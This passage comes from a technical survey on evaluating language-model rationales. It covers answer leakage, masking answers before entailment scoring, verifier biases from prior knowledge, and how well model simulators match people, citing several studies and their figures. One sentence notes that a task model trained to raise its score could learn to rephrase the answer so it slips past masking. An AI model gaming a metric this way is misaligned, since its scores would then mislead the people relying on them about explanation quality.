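When He and colleagues had the task model answer first and explain afterward, the explanation prompt repeated the question, added "The answer is" and the model's answer, and asked for the reasoning behind it. The prompt therefore contained the leaking statement, with no instruction not to copy it. In one set of examples, the paper prints four rationales by LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model, and all four state the answer. The cupcake rationale uses the word "icing" six times, and its first and last sentences both identify the white substance as icing. Another, for a question about what a bottle contains, begins by describing a person holding "the bottle of spices", which assumes the answer.

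Recent work on mathematical reasoning suggests that this kind of prompt changes how a model argues. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 problems, both from the problem alone and from a prompt that added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. Among solutions that ended with the correct answer, 26.6% had already stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning when the model hadn't seen the answer, compared with 47.4% when it had.

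The instruction mattered more than seeing the answer. When Lee and colleagues still showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the share fell to 36.0%. They also trained models on the solutions, and those trained on reasoning written toward a known answer scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics test than those trained on ordinary solutions. With more neutral instructions and the answer still visible, the gap was about one point.

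This evidence is indirect. A mathematical solution always states its answer eventually, so Lee and colleagues measured how early the answer came, not whether it leaked. They also found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests, which are closer to most questions in this literature. But asking a model to "explain the reasoning behind your answer" is much like asking it to argue toward a known conclusion, so the prompt very likely encourages models to start from the answer.

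Hiding the answer from the model that writes the rationale doesn't prevent leakage either. Sun and colleagues trained T5 models to write rationales from the question and options alone. Annotators found leaks in 41% of the rationales from the model trained on CoS-E and 64% from the model trained on ECQA. Both models had learned from human explanations that leaked even more often.

### Entailment without masking

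For some purposes the answer should stay in the rationale. Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022), in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, wanted to know whether a model's rationale and answer matched. They trained a "student" model to answer questions about a passage by selecting a short extract and using only that extract to answer. The student also added notes in brackets explaining what pronouns and descriptions referred to, as in "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun". The much larger "teacher" model, PaLM, received the whole passage and produced a rationale and an answer together.

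An entailment model then judged whether each rationale entailed a sentence of the form: The answer to "[question]" is "[answer]". These are the shares that passed, on two reading-comprehension datasets:

| Dataset | Student, with notes | Teacher, with notes | Teacher, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoRef | 64% | 47% | 36% |
| SQuAD | 81% | 76% | 75.5% |

When Eisenstein and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that they no longer matched the answers, fewer than 1% passed.

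These figures measure consistency, so a low one means that a model's rationales often don't lead to its own answer. They also show that an unmasked score isn't always close to 1. The rationales in this study were mostly extracts from the passage, and an extract can contain the answer without connecting it to the question. Connecting the two is harder in QuoRef because its questions often depend on working out who "she" or "the goddess" is.

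Masking would ruin this test. If the question is who revived Eshmun, the reader needs the sentence about the grieving goddess as evidence, but with her name masked, it no longer supports "Astarte revived Eshmun". The case for masking is therefore strong when a rationale is supposed to supply reasons, but weak when it is meant to show where a text states the answer.

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, turn the triviality of restating the answer into a requirement for measures of consistency. If ρ(r, ŷ) is the consistency of a rationale r with the predicted answer ŷ, then

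argmax over r of ρ(r, ŷ) = ŷ

The "rationale" most consistent with an answer is the answer itself, so a good measure of consistency should give it the top score, even though it should score near the bottom on a good measure of explanation quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues report only unmasked results, while He and colleagues report only masked ones, so neither paper shows how much masking changes the scores. One example suggests the difference can be very large. Asked about the color of some pants, LLaVA answered "pink" and explained that "The man is wearing pink pajamas", an unusual choice for a casual setting. The masked score was 0.025, because nothing else in the rationale points to pink. With "pink" left in, the rationale nearly states the hypothesis. Measuring the difference properly would only require running the same verifier on the same rationales with and without masking.

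### Whether leakage is a fault

Hase and colleagues say they don't think leaking explanations are bad. Sun and colleagues agree that leakage doesn't make a rationale less useful to people, and that it is natural for an explanation to lead explicitly to the answer. Someone explaining why mushrooms belong in the refrigerator will probably mention the refrigerator, and avoiding the word would make the explanation harder to follow.

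This seems right, and it means that leakage is a problem for the measurement and not necessarily for the explanation. A person reading a rationale usually has the answer already, so a sentence that repeats it makes little difference to them, but it can raise an automatic score from near 0 to near 1. Jiang and colleagues use this to test any measure of rationale quality. The three facts about Chuck Norris should score about the same with or without "The answer is True" added, and both versions should score well above that sentence alone.

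## What masking the answer removes, and what it leaves behind

Masking is meant to remove the answer from a rationale and leave the reasons. But it works on strings of letters, and a rationale can reveal the answer in almost any wording. Masking can therefore miss a restated answer, and it can also delete a word that was part of the reasoning.

### Masking one answer or all of them

He and colleagues mask rationales differently for two scores in the same paper. For the entailment score, they replace every occurrence of the task model's answer with a mask token. For the contrastiveness score, they have GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, mask every answer option. This score is the entailment probability of the task model's answer divided by the total for all the options.

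The contrastiveness score needs the wider masking because it tests each option as a hypothesis. For example, one question about a photograph is "What is the descriptive word for this surface?", with the options "barren", "crowded", "minimalist" and "empty". LLaVA answered "empty", but also called the surface "a minimalist and uncluttered space" in its rationale. Masking only "empty" would leave "minimalist" in the rationale and give that option an unfair advantage.

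Exact replacement is fast and repeatable, and anyone can work out by hand what it will do to a rationale. However, the results depend on details that the paper's description leaves out. One is whether matching is case-sensitive. If it is, the program masked nothing in the noon example, and the score of 0.98 included the leak it was supposed to exclude. Another is whether the program replaces an answer that occurs inside a longer word. Anyone who wants to build on the scores should check both points in the code that He and colleagues released.

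GPT-4o could recognize "emptiness" as a form of "empty", which exact replacement can't do. Whether it does depends on its prompt, which the paper doesn't include, though it includes the prompts for many other steps. A language model may also mask the same text differently on different runs, or change other words while copying it.

The questions from blind and low-vision users come without options, so GPT-4o also generates three wrong answers for each one from the picture and the correct answer. It then masks those in the rationale too, although the task model was never given them. The masked text therefore depends partly on which wrong answers GPT-4o generated.

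### Pink, empty and spices

He and colleagues print several of LLaVA's rationales with their scores, but without the masked versions. This table applies exact replacement to three of them, ignoring capital letters:

| Question | Answer | Around the mask | What else remains | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What color are those pants? | pink | "The man is wearing MASK pajamas" | The pajamas are an unusual choice for a casual setting | 0.025 |
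| What is the descriptive word for this surface? | empty | "described as MASK" | "no other objects or items on the surface"; "the emptiness of the surface" | 0.964 |
| What is in this bottle? | spices | "the bottle of MASK" | Someone is probably using it to season food; "different spice blends" | 0.999 |

The procedure should give the first rationale a score near 0. The other two rationales still contain a form of the answer. "Emptiness" remains because the "y" in "empty" becomes an "i", so the string "empty" doesn't occur in it. "Spice" remains in "spice blends" because the answer is plural.

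The surviving words "emptiness" and "spice" may explain the two high scores, but both rationales also contain other support. A surface with no objects on it is empty, and a bottle that people use to season food probably does contain spices. The noon rationale scored 0.98 with no form of "noon" left in it, assuming that the program ignored capital letters. The cupcake rationale had no form of "icing" left and scored 0.391. Five examples are too few to separate the effect of a surviving word from the effect of the reasons around it. Deleting "emptiness" and "spice" and running the verifier again would test this directly.

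### Leaks that exact replacement misses

The simplest leaks that masking misses are other forms of the answer word. Synonyms are harder to list in advance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another small open model, answered "keyboard" when asked "What's this?" about a blurry photograph. Its rationale describes "an electronic keyboard or synthesizer" with keys like a piano's. Masking "keyboard" leaves "synthesizer" and the mention of piano keys in the rationale.

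An answer of several words can still leak in part after the exact phrase is masked. When GPT-4o identified a picture as "downtown Toronto", its rationale used that phrase three times and also mentioned a Toronto-Dominion logo on one of the buildings. Exact replacement removes the phrase but leaves "Toronto" in the bank's name. Here the bank's name is also the best evidence in the rationale, so removing it would do more harm than good.

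Definitions raise the same difficulty. "No other objects or items on the surface" is roughly what "empty" means, but it is also the natural reason for choosing "empty" to describe a surface. Likewise, the sun's position is part of the definition of noon, but a person could also observe it in a photograph. Masking doesn't remove such phrases, which seems right, but a rationale can therefore score high by giving the answer in other words.

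The disco question from *RORA* is a clearer case of a leak without a reason. After a program masks "Rio de Janeiro", the human explanation still describes a huge seaside city in Brazil, famous for its Copacabana and Ipanema beaches, and still contains the sentence "The town MASK is known for disco." A verifier with some geographical knowledge could identify the city from its beaches and fill in the mask. That would restore the whole hypothesis, although nothing in the explanation shows why the city is known for disco.

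Option letters cause a different problem, because a rationale can give the answer as a letter or as the option's text. On He and colleagues' difficult academic questions, if the program masks only the letter that the task model chose, the text of that option remains in the rationale. If it masks only the text, a phrase like "so option B is correct" remains. The leftover letter reveals less to the verifier, which has no list of options, than it would to a simulator that sees them.

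Exact replacement gives almost no protection on yes/no questions. In Jiang and colleagues' example about Chuck Norris, the answer is "True", so masking turns "The answer is True" into "The answer is MASK". But it doesn't change the vacuous rationale "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", because "true" isn't in it, and the verifier receives a sentence identical to the hypothesis. A bare statement of the answer can also get through. In another of their examples, which asks whether the Great Wall of China could connect two baseball teams, the answer is again "True", but GPT-4's rationale ends with "yes", which masking "True" doesn't remove.

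Rationales can also list rejected options. In one of He and colleagues' prompts, a rationale about a man waiting for a delivery includes the claim that the other options, "such as a skateboarder, train, or cab", don't seem relevant. Masking "delivery" leaves this list in place, which hints that the answer is an option not on it.

Masking every option has the opposite effect, because the rejected alternatives then appear only as "MASK, MASK, or MASK". A sentence such as "It can't be a cab, because there is no road" would lose "cab", the word that makes it useful. He and colleagues designed contrastiveness to reward rationales that rule out the alternatives, but this masking removes the names of those alternatives before the rationale reaches the verifier.

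### Evidence that masking deletes

"Pink" is the only correct answer in the table above, and it has by far the lowest score. Its rationale is also accurate, if limited. People usually call something pink only because it looks pink, so masking the color leaves nothing to support the answer. Other questions about what someone can see directly will have the same problem.

Questions about written text raise a similar problem. Asked "What does the screen say?", GPT-4o answered "set up windows" and quoted the words on the screen, including "Set Up Windows". A masking program that ignores capitalization would delete this quotation, even though it is the evidence for the answer. It would also leave an earlier mention of "the setup process for Windows 7 Home Premium", which leaks the answer.

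Short answers can also occur inside unrelated words. If the answer is "red" and the program replaces every match, "ingredient" becomes "ingMASKient". Replacing only whole words avoids this, but it leaves "spices" unmasked when the answer is "spice". Replacing every match would mask all but the final "s".

An answer option can also be a whole word within a longer option. For a question about where some people are playing with a body board, the correct answer is "room", and one of the wrong answers GPT-4o generated is "living room". A program that masks "room" first will turn "living room" into "living MASK" and then fail to find the longer option, so it needs to mask the longest option first.

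Masking every option can remove more text from a rationale when there are more options. The academic questions have ten each, so if the options were ten organs of the body, a rationale that compared them would lose many of its nouns. An option can also be a word from the question. One of the rejected options for the disco question appears to be "town", in which case masking every option would remove what the question asks about.

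*RORA* also removes words that give away the answer but, unlike plain masking, then uses a language model to fill the gaps. Jiang and colleagues found that the model usually restores words with no strong link to the answer, so removing too many words does little harm.

### The sentence around the mask

Even when masking removes every form of the answer, it leaves the rest of the sentence that contained it. After masking, the cupcake rationale begins, "The white substance on top of the cupcakes is MASK." The hypothesis is presumably the same sentence with "icing" at the end. A verifier could treat the mask as a blank and classify the premise as supporting the hypothesis because every other word matches.

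The published scores suggest that this doesn't happen automatically. The cupcake rationale scored only 0.391, although its first sentence matches the hypothesis except for one word. Contrastiveness is another rough check, because every option fits the same blank. If the verifier only filled in blanks, each of the four options should get about 25% of the total probability. "Icing" got 99.6%, so the verifier must have relied mostly on something else, perhaps the statements that the substance is a common cupcake topping and part of the decoration.

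The bottle example is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's invented alternatives to "spices" were "pen", "laser pointer" and "small torch", and "spices" got only 55.5% of the total. If the probability for "spices" stayed at 0.999, the total for all four was 0.999 / 0.555 = 1.80, which leaves about 0.80 for the three alternatives, even though none of them is a seasoning. One explanation is that the verifier was partly filling the blank in "the bottle of MASK". Another is that GPT-4o also masked "spice" in "spice blends", which lowered the probability for "spices", so the 55.5% is a ratio of smaller numbers. The paper doesn't give the separate probabilities needed to choose between these explanations.

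Jiang and colleagues give a different argument against plain masking in an appendix to *RORA*. They measure a rationale's quality by training an evaluator to predict the answer from it, and in pilot experiments they found that evaluators could exploit traces left by masking. For example, in "She MASK eat meat", the verb is "eat" and not "eats", so the hidden word is probably an auxiliary like "doesn't". If negated sentences tend to go with the answer "False", an evaluator can learn to predict "False" from the grammar alone. It may also learn that different words are masked in rationales for different answers. Jiang and colleagues don't report how large these effects were.

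They also explain why it wouldn't help to train the evaluator on masked and unmasked copies of each rationale and look for a rule that works on both. Suppose that a visible leak always reveals the correct answer. When a mask hides the leak and the rationale's reasons fit the question, the answer is "True" 90% of the time. An evaluator can use the leak when it is there and the reasons when it isn't, and no other rule would do better on either copy. Its average loss, the penalty for giving the correct answer too little probability, is then 0 with the leak. Without it, the loss is

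−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

The evaluator still does better on rationales that leak, so its scores still favor them.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to He and colleagues' verifier. They never train it on masked rationales labelled with answers, so it can't learn which patterns of masks go with which answers in a particular dataset. But it can still use grammar to test the candidate that the hypothesis supplies for each gap. For example, "MASK are commonly used in cooking" needs a plural noun, so "spices" fits and "salt" doesn't. This is weak evidence, since many other words fit too.

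Even with the verifier unchanged, a task model trained to raise its score could learn to write "emptiness" instead of "empty".

### Anonymous labels and a baseline that names the class

Researchers can also hide an answer by renaming it. Poché and colleagues did this in some experiments with simulators of a text classifier, replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1". A simulator then can't just classify each text itself, because the labels don't show which classes they stand for. It has to infer this from practice examples and their explanations.

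These tests used concept-based explanations, which describe what the classifier has learned as a set of concepts, each represented by a few words. Poché and colleagues added a baseline they call "classes-as-concepts", in which the only concept for each class is the class's own name. If the classifier labels a biography "Class_0", the explanation is just "surgeon". The simulator can learn from this what "Class_0" means, but not how the classifier recognizes surgeons.

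The baseline outscored every other concept-based method with every type of anonymized prompt. This is a clear case in which hiding the answer's name made an empty explanation look like the best one, although the comparison used a 9-billion-parameter simulator and didn't include free-text rationales.

Poché and colleagues point out that removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms and descriptions can also reveal the class. One of the genuine methods in their study described the class "dentist" with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". A reader would recognize the class from that list even if "dentist" were masked.

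They recommend including a baseline that only leaks the label whenever a study uses anonymized classes. For the entailment score, the natural equivalent is a masked vacuous rationale. A researcher only needs to take the hypothesis the procedure has already produced, mask the answer, and use the result as the premise. On the cupcake question, this would test whether "The white substance on top of the cupcakes is MASK" supports the same sentence with "icing" in place of MASK.

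The average over a whole dataset would show how much of the score comes from the sentence around the mask and from any information the verifier already has about the answer. A genuine rationale should score well above this baseline. For yes/no questions, the premise would usually be identical to the hypothesis, so the failure would be obvious.

### Finding leaks with exact matches and model judges

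Some 2026 projects on mathematical and logical reasoning use more flexible ways to detect leaks. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one model's reasoning to another model and studied whether the second model followed the argument or copied the answer. They split each rationale into ten segments, revealed them one at a time, and looked for the first segment that explicitly stated the correct answer.

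For problems from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number, a program searched for the answer as a separate number, so 17 wouldn't match 170. That search wouldn't work for multiple-choice questions or for logic puzzles whose solution is a filled-in grid, so a language model judged those. Its instructions were to count only a complete answer in one continuous statement, and not to solve the problem, give credit for hints, or combine pieces from separate steps. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 of its judgments on each of the two datasets and agreed with all of them. With samples of that size, the error rate on each dataset could still be as high as about 6%.

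The leaks mattered most in mathematics. When the second model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers on AIME came in or after the segment that stated the answer. This figure counts only problems that the first model solved and the second eventually got right. On the multiple-choice questions, 64.4% of first correct answers came before that segment, probably because the second model could often answer from its own knowledge.

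On the puzzles, 40.1% came before the complete solution appeared. But a second judge, which tracked each cell of the grid separately, found that an average of 82.8% of the cells had already been revealed by the time the second model first got a puzzle right. A check for the complete answer would have missed these partial leaks, much as exact replacement misses "Toronto" in the name of a bank.

Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, trained a small model to write hints that help a larger one solve mathematics problems. Their judge flagged a hint if it stated the correct answer or an equivalent value, so it should catch "0.5" when the answer is 1/2. It flagged 0.44% of hints, and 3% of problems had at least one flagged hint. These rates are much lower than those for human rationales. But the researchers instructed the small model not to solve the problem or compute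 the final answer, and a task model explaining its own answer has no such instruction.

Both projects looked for the correct answer. To check rationales, a judge would need to look for the task model's answer instead, which it could do after masking. It would probably detect that "the emptiness of the surface" still means "empty" and that "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" still answers the question. For numerical answers, matching standalone numbers takes less compute, but it would miss "a dozen" for 12 and flag a 12 that appeared for an unrelated reason.

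A judge with similar instructions would probably not mark definitions as leaks, because both prompts count only a stated answer as a leak. "No other objects or items on the surface" would count as a hint. A stricter rule could exclude it, but that would remove the best reason for calling a surface empty.

Removing whole statements might work better than masking words. For a different measure in the same paper, He and colleagues have GPT-4o split a rationale into separate pieces of information and keep only those that don't mean the same as the hypothesis. They only check whether anything is left, but the remaining pieces could also serve as the premise for the entailment score. In the surface example, this should remove the sentence that calls the surface empty and keep the observation that there is nothing on it. The verifier would then have no blank to fill. But the score would depend on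 a language model's judgment of which statements mean the same thing, which is harder to check than a search for a word.

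## The entailment model as a stand-in for a reader

The verifier scores how well the words left after masking support the answer. It stands in for a person who reads the rationale with the answer removed and judges whether the answer follows. It is a good substitute only if its scores largely match people's judgments and are based on the rationale rather than on information it learned in training.

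### How the verifier was trained

Sanyal and colleagues started from Flan-T5-xxl, a version of T5 already trained to follow written instructions on about 1,800 tasks. They trained it further on four datasets:

- ANLI, a set of inference pairs that people wrote with a model in the loop to make them difficult
- RACE, reading questions from school English exams
- ECQA, the human explanations for CommonsenseQA
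- StrategyQA, yes/no questions with explanations

For the last three, they turned each question and answer into a statement, as the scoring procedure does.

Each training example had one premise p and two hypotheses, h and a weaker one, h′. The model incurred a loss unless h scored higher than h′ by at least a margin m:

loss = max(0, s(p, h′) − s(p, h) + m)

With a margin of 0.3, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.1, while scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give none. The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, presumably a misprint, since that would reward the weaker hypothesis. Some weaker hypotheses came from wrong answer options. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest, with instructions to contradict the premise and avoid words like "not" and "never".

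This loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so a score of 0.75 need not mean that three out of four such hypotheses follow. It also compares two hypotheses under the same premise. Scoring rationales requires comparing different premises, usually with different hypotheses, which the verifier was not directly trained to do.

A model could even reduce the loss without using the premise, if the stronger hypotheses tend to sound more like true statements or if their wording gives them away. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained classifiers on only the hypotheses from inference datasets written by language models. The classifiers still did better than always guessing the most common label, partly because single words indicated the label. Banning "not" and "never" removes the most obvious clues but may leave others.

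Sanyal and colleagues tested the verifier on ten datasets using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "support" and "not support". A label's F1 score combines the share of its predictions that are correct with the share of its cases that the model finds. The verifier averaged 0.78, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4, 0.72 for GPT-3.5 and 0.71 for Flan-T5-xxl without the extra training.

The verifier's score of 0.48 on ECQA is low because every ECQA pair in the test has the label "support". A single wrong "not support" makes the F1 for that label 0 and halves the average. The F1 for "support" must therefore have been about 0.96, which means the verifier accepted roughly 92% of the explanations. That rate is less impressive because these explanations were unmasked and most ECQA explanations state the answer.

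Anyone who downloads the verifier should first try it on a few obvious pairs. In the example on the Hugging Face page, the premise is that fossil fuels are natural resources and coal is a fossil fuel, and the hypothesis is that coal is a natural resource. The output printed below the code is "False". The benchmark results suggest that the verifier doesn't usually fail on such simple pairs, but the page doesn't explain this result.

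### Where people and models differ

Sanyal and colleagues also had online workers judge 1,000 of the test pairs, 100 from each dataset, with three votes per pair. They compared the workers with GPT-4 and other existing models but not with their own verifier, so the results are only a rough guide to how the verifier differs from people.

On average, people and GPT-4 did about equally well, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75. But people were 0.13 ahead on a dataset about everyday social situations, and GPT-4 was 0.13 ahead on one with longer and more unusual stories. Computer science students then sorted 400 pairs from the four datasets with the largest gaps by what a reader would need to do:

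| What the pair requires | Share of pairs | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| One easy step from the premise | about 25% | People, slightly |
| Several steps, or combining several facts | about 20% | GPT-4 |
| General knowledge missing from the premise | about 30% | About equal |
| Details of the particular situation missing from the premise | about 25% | About equal, and both found these harder |

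Within the third row, people were better at filling in common sense about everyday life, and GPT-4 was better at filling in facts about named people and things. Many rationales for commonsense questions are short and concern everyday life, so a model may be weaker than people on these rationales. In the last row, both people and GPT-4 tended to invent the missing details.

People also disagreed with each other. Two workers gave the same judgment only 54% of the time on the dataset about social situations and 51% of the time on the one with longer stories, so a verifier can't closely match "the reader" on pairs like these.

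### Background knowledge and prior belief

Rationales rarely entail their answers in a strict sense. The rationale that someone is using a bottle to season food supports the answer "spices" only for a reader who knows what spices are for. A verifier that used no background knowledge would score almost every rationale near 0, so the procedure needs one that fills such gaps.

But the same knowledge can lead the verifier to accept the hypothesis whatever the rationale contains. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' examples, the premise gives Brian De Palma's date of birth and describes him as an American film director and screenwriter, and the hypothesis calls him award-winning. The premise doesn't mention awards, so a reader who accepts the hypothesis is relying on what they already know about him.

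In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in three large models. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the relation in the premise with a random one but kept the names. For example, with the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas". A manual check found that the new premise entailed the hypothesis in only about 10% of cases.

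LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailment" when it had already labeled the hypothesis true. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Instructing the models to ignore memorized information changed little.

The bias also made models miss valid inferences about unfamiliar facts. When the pair was about India exporting rice, a model could recognize the hypothesis as a known fact. McKenna and colleagues replaced such names with random ones, as in Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples. This change doesn't affect whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, but when the replacements were common names, the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 recognized fell from 92% to 55%.

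Masking doesn't protect against this bias. It removes the answer from the rationale, but the hypothesis still has to state the answer in full, so the verifier can recognize a familiar fact there.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the harm by using only premises that the model already classifies as true. Anything that follows from a true premise is also true, so the model's prior classification of a conclusion tends to agree with entailment. This doesn't help with scoring rationales, because the score should apply to a rationale as written, and a rationale for a wrong answer often contains false statements.

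Newer models may be less affected. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that current models were less prone than the previous generation to judge a pair from its hypothesis alone. But its hypotheses came from research mathematics, such as "Topological functor is a notion of categorical topology". A model is less likely to strongly favor one answer on these than on whether copper conducts electricity. The verifier used by He and colleagues also belongs to the older generation, since its base model dates from 2022.

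Prior belief also complicates the main evidence that the verifier is useful. Sanyal and colleagues had a task model produce 40 rationales and answers for each question, then took a majority vote among the five with the highest entailment scores. Compared with a vote among all 40, this raised average accuracy on three multiple-choice datasets from 58.6% to 67.0% for UL2, an older language model, and from 87.3% to 89.0% for ChatGPT. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the gains to removing rationales that don't support their answers. But accuracy would also rise if the verifier had learned many of the correct answers and gave higher scores to rationales that ended in them, whether or not those rationales supported them.

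### Scoring the hypothesis without the rationale

A simple check is to run the verifier again on the same hypothesis with an uninformative premise. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) did this to entailment models by replacing every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa, a smaller text model, was 23.3 percentage points more accurate on hypotheses known to be easy to label without a premise than on hard ones. Because every premise was the same, that gap could come only from the hypotheses.

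For rationales, the second result can serve as a baseline:

added support = P(masked rationale entails h) − P(uninformative premise entails h)

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Hypothesis | Masked rationale | Score with rationale | Score with "Something is happening." | Added support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper conducts electricity. | MASK is a common material in homes. | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
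| The man is waiting for a taxi. | He is standing at the curb with his suitcases, watching the traffic. | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| A whale is a fish. | Whales live in water and have fins. | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The copper rationale gives no reason to think that copper conducts electricity, yet it has the highest entailment score before the subtraction and the lowest after it. The whale rationale gives a real reason for a false answer. The verifier's low confidence in that answer lowers the rationale's entailment score, but the rationale moves up to second after the subtraction because of the reason it gives. The average score is 0.68, and the average with the uninformative premise is 0.33, so about half of the total in this example does not come from the rationales.

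This subtraction is the closest equivalent to the question-only baseline in simulatability. The hypothesis combines the question and the answer, so its score without a rationale roughly measures how believable the answer already was. Unlike the entailment score, the difference can be negative if a rationale makes the answer less believable.

The two baselines still differ, because a simulator chooses among the options and the verifier doesn't receive them. A researcher could get closer to the simulator's baseline by calculating contrastiveness with the uninformative premise in place of the rationale.

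Subtracting the baseline also gives a low score to even a good explanation of a familiar fact. With a baseline of 0.85, a perfect rationale for the copper answer could add only 0.15. One remedy is to compare log-odds, which for this verifier are z(Yes) − z(No), the difference between its two raw outputs. A rationale that raised the copper score from 0.85 to 0.99 would add 0.14 in probability but 2.9 in log-odds, almost as much as the 3.0 for the taxi rationale.

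The choice of uninformative premise matters too. An empty premise is simplest, but the verifier was trained on premises that contain text, so its output for an empty one might be unpredictable. A masked rationale from an unrelated question is closer in length and style to the rationale being scored, and it also contains the mask token. Averaging over several such rationales would reduce the effect of any one.

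He and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind for their entailment score. The problem is probably smaller for photographs, because the verifier has no prior information about the time of day in a particular picture. With the masked noon rationale as the premise, "morning" scored only 0.01, so the verifier wasn't giving every time of day a high score. The difficult academic questions are a greater concern, because their correct answers often state general facts that a language model could have learned.

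Another approach is to train a model to score separately whether a statement is true and whether it follows from its premises, as Tafjord and colleagues did with Entailer. To get training data, they had an early version of the system write proofs of wrong answers. One such proof concludes that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the conclusion and the second premise are false. Online workers labelled the truth of the premises and the validity of the inference separately, adding about 7,000 truth labels and 3,400 validity labels. Training on such examples should make a verifier's judgment of an inference depend at least somewhat less on whether the conclusion is true.

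### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Language models that act as simulators also rely on prior knowledge. In their study of text classifiers, Poché and colleagues tested four simulators, Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, on six datasets of news stories, film reviews, short biographies and expressions of emotion. Given only the task and the class names, simulators could score above 0.7 on several of the datasets.

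Other prompts added explanations of the classifier's behavior, 20 practice texts with the classifier's answers, or both. The explanations were lists of concepts, highlighted words or free-text rationales.

For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally added one to three percentage points, and rationales made no reliable difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually did worse with explanations than without. The predictions also changed little, since any two types of prompt led to the same prediction 77 to 90% of the time.

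The IMDB film reviews show most clearly that the simulators were judging the texts for themselves. Without practice texts, all four matched the correct label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time, so they missed most of its mistakes.

The quality of the explanations didn't seem to matter much either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words like "teeth", while another offered only academic words, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", as evidence against the class. Both averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was harder for the simulators.

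The explanations may have contained little new information, so Poché and colleagues don't conclude that simulators ignore them. The rationales in particular came from separate small language models, so they might not have revealed how the classifier tends to behave. Besides over-sampling the task model's errors and including a baseline that leaks the label, Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results, repeating the test enough times for stable estimates, and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance. They also recommend new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from its training.

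These simulators were general language models of up to 15 billion parameters that predicted classes without a reasoning step, and none was an entailment verifier. The verifier doesn't see the text or picture that the task model saw, so it has less opportunity to solve the task itself. The 0.7 result therefore can't be used to estimate the verifier's bias, but it is a reason to measure that bias with an uninformative premise, which plays the same role as the prompt with only the class names.

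### How well model simulators matched people

The most direct comparison with human simulators is still the one by Hase and colleagues on 600 data points. The three authors made 1,800 predictions, because each data point needed one from the question alone, one from the explanation alone and one from both. No author saw the same data point in more than one of these forms. Unlike T5, the authors were not trained on the task model's answers.

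People and T5 agreed fairly well about leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.53. In most disagreements, a person could work out the answer from the explanation alone and T5 couldn't.

The correlation of 0.29 for whether an explanation helped was much weaker. This table counts the data points by the effect the explanation had on each kind of simulator:

| Effect on T5 | Misled the person | No effect on the person | Helped the person |
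|---|---|---|---|
| Misled T5 | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| No effect on T5 | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Helped T5 | 5 | 104 | 50 |

The two columns of effects match in 351 cases, or 58.5%. Always guessing "no effect" would have matched the human result in 73% of cases. That comparison is slightly biased against T5, because Hase and colleagues chose the sample to include many cases where an explanation had changed T5's prediction. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.50 for leakage and 0.18 for the effect of the explanation.

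An explanation helped T5 and misled the person, or the reverse, in only 11 of 600 cases. In most disagreements, the explanation changed T5's prediction but not the person's. The average effect in this sample was 12 percentage points for T5 and 8 for people, so results from a model simulator can overstate how much explanations matter to human readers.

People were also better than T5 at predicting human answers, while T5 was better at predicting a model's. The gap averaged about 13 percentage points. A rationale may therefore help a model in ways that it doesn't help a person. Crowd ratings didn't show which simulator to trust, because raters scored explanations that had helped T5 no higher than those that had made no difference.

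The newer evidence is more encouraging, but it concerns a different judgment. He and colleagues had two experts rate the contrastiveness of 100 explanations and compared the ratings with their automatic score, which uses the same verifier. They counted scores of at least 0.5 as high. Kappa was 0.44 and 0.39 between the score and the two experts, and 0.46 between the experts. With only 100 examples, these differences are too small to mean much, so the score agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

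One of the experts was an author of the paper, and both judged how well an explanation ruled out the alternatives rather than predicting the task model's answer. Contrastiveness also divides by the total for all the options, which partly cancels the verifier's general tendency to accept hypotheses. The entailment score has no such correction, and He and colleagues didn't include it in this check.

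## Other corrections for leakage: grouping, conditioning and retraining

Masking edits the rationale before the verifier scores it, while other corrections leave it unchanged and change the measurement. LAS sorts rationales by whether they leak the answer and averages each group separately. REV measures only what a rationale adds to a restatement of the answer, and RORA trains an evaluator to ignore the words that leak the answer. All three compare predictions with and without the rationale, which the entailment score doesn't do.

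### LAS: separate averages for rationales that leak

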